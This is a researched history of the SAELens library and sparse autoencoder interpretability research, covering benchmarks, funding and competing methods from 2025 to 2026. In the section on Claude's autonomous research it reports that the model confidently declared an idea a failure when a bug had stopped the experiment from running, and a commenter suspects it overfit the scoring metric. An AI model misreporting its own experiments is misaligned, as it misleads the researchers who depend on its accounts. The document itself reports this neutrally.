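The most useful reply came in May 2025 from Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov. They reported that leaving out latents with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times better, and competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. A description on Neuronpedia mostly reflects the text that activates a latent, and a latent that recognises a concept may do little to produce it. AxBench therefore seems to be stronger evidence against picking latents by their descriptions than against steering with SAEs in general, although a visitor to Neuronpedia would naturally pick them that way. The argument continued, and a paper called *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders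 can outperform simple baselines* had appeared by June 2026.

The more influential criticism came in March 2025 from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious safety problems, they should already help with something simpler. The task they chose was detecting users' harmful intent, including in prompts with jailbreaks (text added to trick a model into complying).

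They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They hoped that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

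The opposite happened:

| Classifier | Training data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE latent | Poor fit | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Good fit | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the real activations, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information. The latents did help the team find flaws in its data, such as prompts of one type ending in brackets. The team removed these flaws before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes.

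Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs looked promising for finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well when the researchers tried them. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they wrote that they had "really wanted SAEs to win". The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

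Smith and colleagues decided to make SAE research a lower priority, citing these results, absorption, and failures in steering models and removing knowledge from them. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but didn't call the method useless.

Marks, the co-author of dictionary_learning, objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than a linear probe in this comparison, because the probe learns from labelled examples of the exact concept and limiting a classifier to a few latents needn't make it generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and exclude the irrelevant ones, which could remove a known bias without labelled examples of it. But he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had worked well on his own example of removing such a bias, so the task was easier than he had believed.

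A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was based on many disappointments. A narrow loss would have been acceptable, the team member said, but such a large gap suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Marks' objection is persuasive about what this one experiment can prove, but it does less to explain why good uses were so hard to find. Marks also agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds.

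The risk for SAELens was that fewer people would want to train SAEs. Supporting related methods such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, would only partly reduce this risk, because Smith and colleagues doubted that those would transform the field either. Neuronpedia could adapt more easily, since it had already added AxBench's concepts as an alternative to SAE latents.

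A shared library was still useful for the work the critics recommended. Smith and colleagues remained enthusiastic about using SAEs to investigate puzzling model behaviour, and researchers can often load an existing SAE for this. They also wanted training to take less compute and wanted direct attempts to fix known faults, and they praised Matryoshka SAEs for reducing absorption. Anyone trying such a fix would need training code that was easy to change.

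## Redesign, a new lead developer and new methods, mid-2025 to December 2026

### Version 6

Before version 6, SAELens kept the options for every type of SAE in one long list, and its training code assumed that activations came from a language model. The first trial version of a redesign came out on April 26, 2025, about a month after Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority. Version 6.0.0 followed on July 14, according to piwheels.

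Each type of SAE now has its own class, a piece of code with only the settings that type needs. For example, a TopK SAE has a setting for k, the number of latents to keep, and a JumpReLU SAE has one for the weight of its L0 penalty. Researchers can add a new design as another class without editing the existing ones. The redesign also separated SAE training from the code that runs a language model, so users can train an SAE on vectors from any source, such as a vision model.

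The redesign meant that people had to rewrite their training scripts. The maintainers moved settings into nested groups. They also deleted many old options, because new users found the long list "confusing and daunting". The deleted options included ghost gradients, the subject of the 2024 fault. In SAELens' migration guide, the maintainers apologise for the inconvenience. They expected most people to load SAEs rather than train them, and they made the change easier for this group. `SAE.from_pretrained` used to return the SAE, its settings and a record of how often each latent was active. It now returns only the SAE, but old code that expects all three still runs, with a warning.

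Changes to default settings are easier to miss. The JumpReLU bandwidth determines how close a latent's value must be to its threshold for the approximate gradient to move the threshold. Its default rose from 0.001 to 0.05. Someone who updates an old script without setting the bandwidth will train a different SAE and see no error message.

After the redesign, SAELens' release notes list 15 versions in October 2025, which added training for Matryoshka SAEs and a way to resume an interrupted run. Five days after adding Matryoshka training, the maintainers corrected it to match the rival library dictionary_learning. SAELens also added support for temporal SAEs, which use information from earlier tokens as well. The first log entry for this work reads "clauded temporal SAE integration", so Anthropic's model Claude probably wrote the first draft. Later changes fixed an encoder that the code had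 never initialised, added a missing scaling factor, and compared the outputs with those of the original implementation.

The October 27 release updated the project's links because the code had moved from Bloom's personal GitHub account to Decode Research's. The move came well after Bloom had left, and it meant the library no longer depended on a former employee's account. In November SAELens was the only public repository on Decode's GitHub page.

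### The handover and two small grants

Tigges also left Decode in 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and has a budget as a Manifund regrantor, then asked Chanin to apply for a grant. In August he gave the full $6,800 for SAELens and other Decode projects. Nanda wrote on Manifund that he admired Lin's engineering but was sad that Tigges, the main person at Decode with a research background, had left. He thought Chanin could fill that gap, and mentioned the paper on absorption. His own team had shifted its work away from SAEs five months earlier, but he still considered Decode's tools valuable to other researchers.

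In December 2025 Decode Research's README still named Bloom, Tigges, Anthony Duong and Chanin as the maintainers, although the first two had moved on. A month later, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) described the library as "actively developed by David Chanin". He had some help, as SAELens' release notes credit Duong with about a dozen suggestions on a single change in October. The README also showed 58 contributors, but many people contribute to a project only once.

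Earlier in 2025 Nanda had given $13,000 to TransformerLens, the library that SAELens normally uses to run models. He had created TransformerLens and declared this as a conflict of interest. The application, Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, lists $10,000 for two months of work by the maintainer Bryce Meyer and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring.

They were building TransformerBridge, which loads models directly from Hugging Face's library. Until then, developers had to rewrite each new model design for TransformerLens and check that the copy gave the same results. Meyer later reported that a trial version covered 90% of existing uses and could in theory load almost 5,000 models, up from 200. He had also found funding for full-time work through the end of the year. TransformerLens 3.0 has since come out, and the library now has two maintainers, Meyer and Jonah Larson.

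Nanda's explanation of the SAELens grant included no comparable plan and was about Chanin's research expertise. At Meyer's rate, $6,800 would pay for about six weeks of work. EPSRC, a UK funding body, and MATS also supported Chanin's research, so they presumably paid for much of the time in which he also maintained the library. Manifund's profile page *Neel Nanda* listed no later grant to either project as of November 2026, though other funders may have given money.

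### Testing SAEs on features that researchers already know

Chanin's research background soon affected the library itself. Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so researchers can only judge an SAE indirectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by making artificial activations from 16,384 features that they choose themselves. They built the benchmark as an extension of SAELens. Each activation vector has 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small:

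x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + s₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + m

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, sᵢ is its strength, and m is a fixed offset. Most strengths are zero, and about 34 features are active in an average vector. The most common feature is active in up to 40% of vectors, and the rarest in about 0.05%.

The program first draws a random number for each feature and activates the feature if the number exceeds a threshold. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to appear together. About two-thirds of the features also belong to trees, which create the conditions that cause absorption. In a tree, a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and two children of the same parent can't be active at once.

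The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features. The benchmark scores it in two main ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures directions. The program pairs latents with features so that the pairs match as well as possible overall, then averages the absolute cosine similarity of each pair. A score of 1 means that the directions are identical.
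- The F1 score measures detection. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it and combines precision P, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, with recall R, the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches. The formula is 2PR/(P + R).

These are the results for the five designs at an L0 of 25, from SAELens' *SynthSAEBench*:

| Design | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
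|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 77.9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 79.5% |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 79.2% |
| Standard L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 83.5% |

Of the designs tested, the Matching Pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but was the worst at detecting features. It picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its F1 and MCC fell. The SAE was using accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the vector.

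Matryoshka SAEs' lead depends partly on L0. At an L0 of 20, JumpReLU and BatchTopK rise to about 0.82 and Matryoshka falls to 0.86. All of them remain well below linear probes trained with the right answers, which average 0.97. The MCC scores are better than they look, because Chanin later trained a decoder using the true feature strengths and got only about 0.87. An SAE with 4,096 latents may therefore not be able to score much higher.

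Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs rather than the hypothesis that concepts are directions. The results support the first part, since the SAEs fell short even where the hypothesis was true by construction. Because the experiment assumed the hypothesis, it can't show whether the hypothesis is true of language models, and SAEs could be limited both by their design and training and by a false hypothesis. The researchers accept that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include, and they recommend the benchmark as a first test before trials on real models.

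Chanin also used it to audit the older benchmarks. He trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data and added deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one, so he knew how good each was before checking whether the other measures gave matching results.

### Claude improves the score

Training an SAE on this data takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card, which makes it practical to try many ideas. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) describes running Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally edited its list of ideas. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and within another day it reached 0.97, the same level as the probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

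Five changes produced the gain. Two were options already in Chanin's code, one was his idea, and two were Claude's ideas. Chanin was most impressed by a new encoder that Claude adapted from a 2010 paper he had never heard of. It estimates the latents, subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the input, and encodes the remainder. It then adds 30% of that result to the first estimate and selects the active latents again. One such correction worked best. More than three made the SAE better at reconstruction but worse at following the true features.

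Claude also confidently reported that an idea didn't work when a bug had prevented the experiment from testing it. Claude found the bug only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running.

A commenter worried that much of the gain might be noise, because Claude had optimised the same score that Chanin used to judge it. Chanin agreed that this probably explained part of the gain. Random variation between training runs can't explain most of it, because the published Matryoshka scores vary by only about 0.002. Claude seems more likely to have found methods suited to this particular artificial data. Another commenter's Claude agents reached 0.989 with a different method, which keeps a latent only if it helps the reconstruction.

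Neither result had carried over to language models. In Chanin's first tests on real activations, the new encoder seemed to break at the 30% setting, and with smaller corrections he couldn't distinguish an improvement from noise. Testing one change properly with SAEBench can cost more than $1,000, about a seventh of Nanda's grant. Chanin said that was too much for an independent researcher to spend without good reason to expect a clear answer.

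### New SAEs for new models

The number of available SAEs kept growing in 2026. Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's successor to Gemma Scope for its Gemma 3 models, has more than 64 million latents, about twice as many as the original, from SAEs and transcoders across ten models. In January, Chanin and colleagues were still uploading its dashboards and descriptions to Neuronpedia.

In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) added eight SAEs from other groups. Adam Karvonen had trained four for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, three came from the Qwen-Scope collection, and Bartosz Cywiński supplied one for Olmo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Chanin made them work with SAELens.

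By June there were 14 SAEs, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026). Decode appears to have trained the six new ones itself, for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3.5 models, and all six are Matryoshka SAEs, the design that did best on its benchmark. The cloud company Modal donated the computing for two. Gemma Scope covered every layer, but each of the 14 covers a single layer near the middle of its model, so a researcher who wants to follow a concept from layer to layer would still have to train more.

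In July Neuronpedia reported "a surge of contributions" to SAELens. It thanked four community members by username, and Chanin for keeping up with fixes and updates. Contributions can add to a maintainer's work as well as reduce it, because somebody has to review each one.

### Newer methods compete for attention

An SAE lists the latents active at one point in a model, but it doesn't explain how they lead to an answer. Circuit tracing tries to explain this with a graph of how latents influence one another and the output. Anthropic's open-source library for this, circuit-tracer, uses transcoders instead of ordinary SAEs. Michael Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Chanin extended it in January to handle any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library. CLT-Forge, a separate library, trains cross-layer transcoders, which read from one layer and help predict the outputs of several later ones. A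 commenter on Chanin's Claude experiment thought interest in cross-layer transcoders had drawn researchers away from SAEs.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic released in May, use text in place of an SAE's latents. One model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that description. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of latents, but the first model can make things up. Lin and Chanin tried giving the first model the directions of SAE latents and sometimes got reasonable labels, more cheaply than with auto-interp. They said they had no idea why this worked.

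The Jacobian lens, another method that Neuronpedia added in 2026, lists words that a model seems to be representing internally without writing them. When Qwen answers a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, "spiders" is at the top of the list. Each model needs its own fitted lens, and by July Neuronpedia offered lenses for 36 models.

Other researchers question whether training an SAE needs to be the first step. *ICA Lens* (2026) uses independent component analysis (ICA), a much older statistical method. ICA looks for directions along which activations have an unusual distribution, because a direction that responds only to certain words or topics will be near zero most of the time and occasionally large. *ICA Lens* recommends trying this method before training a large SAE.

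The more basic challenge comes from people returning to single neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. Tigges, a former SAELens maintainer who had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, led a companion study that argued against the main reason for training SAEs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were sparse and that short descriptions could predict their behaviour.

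*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still be readable if it has the same effect in each. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels, and also when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

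*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse in a similar comparison in 2025, so neurons haven't solved that problem, but they are already in the model and need no training. On November 9, 2026, Neuronpedia returned to its original subject by announcing pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

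### Cheap tools and wrong outputs

In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool with AI was often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They thought the harder problem was finding and organising what people made, so they launched a public directory of tools, papers and replications.

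Decode's next large project was interp-engine, the software that now runs Neuronpedia's models. Lin (2026) released it on August 31 in *Introducing: interp-engine*. It reads and changes activations at 34 standard hook points that have the same names in every model design, which should prevent some of the confusion between libraries that can lead users to the wrong activations. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large model, it processed text more than 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's library. It competes more directly with TransformerLens than with SAELens because it is built to run models.

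Lin built interp-engine with AI assistance and compared its outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models. He found several wrong outputs in the other engines and helped to fix them. His announcement doesn't name the engines or say how large the errors were, so it's hard to know whether they affected anyone's research.
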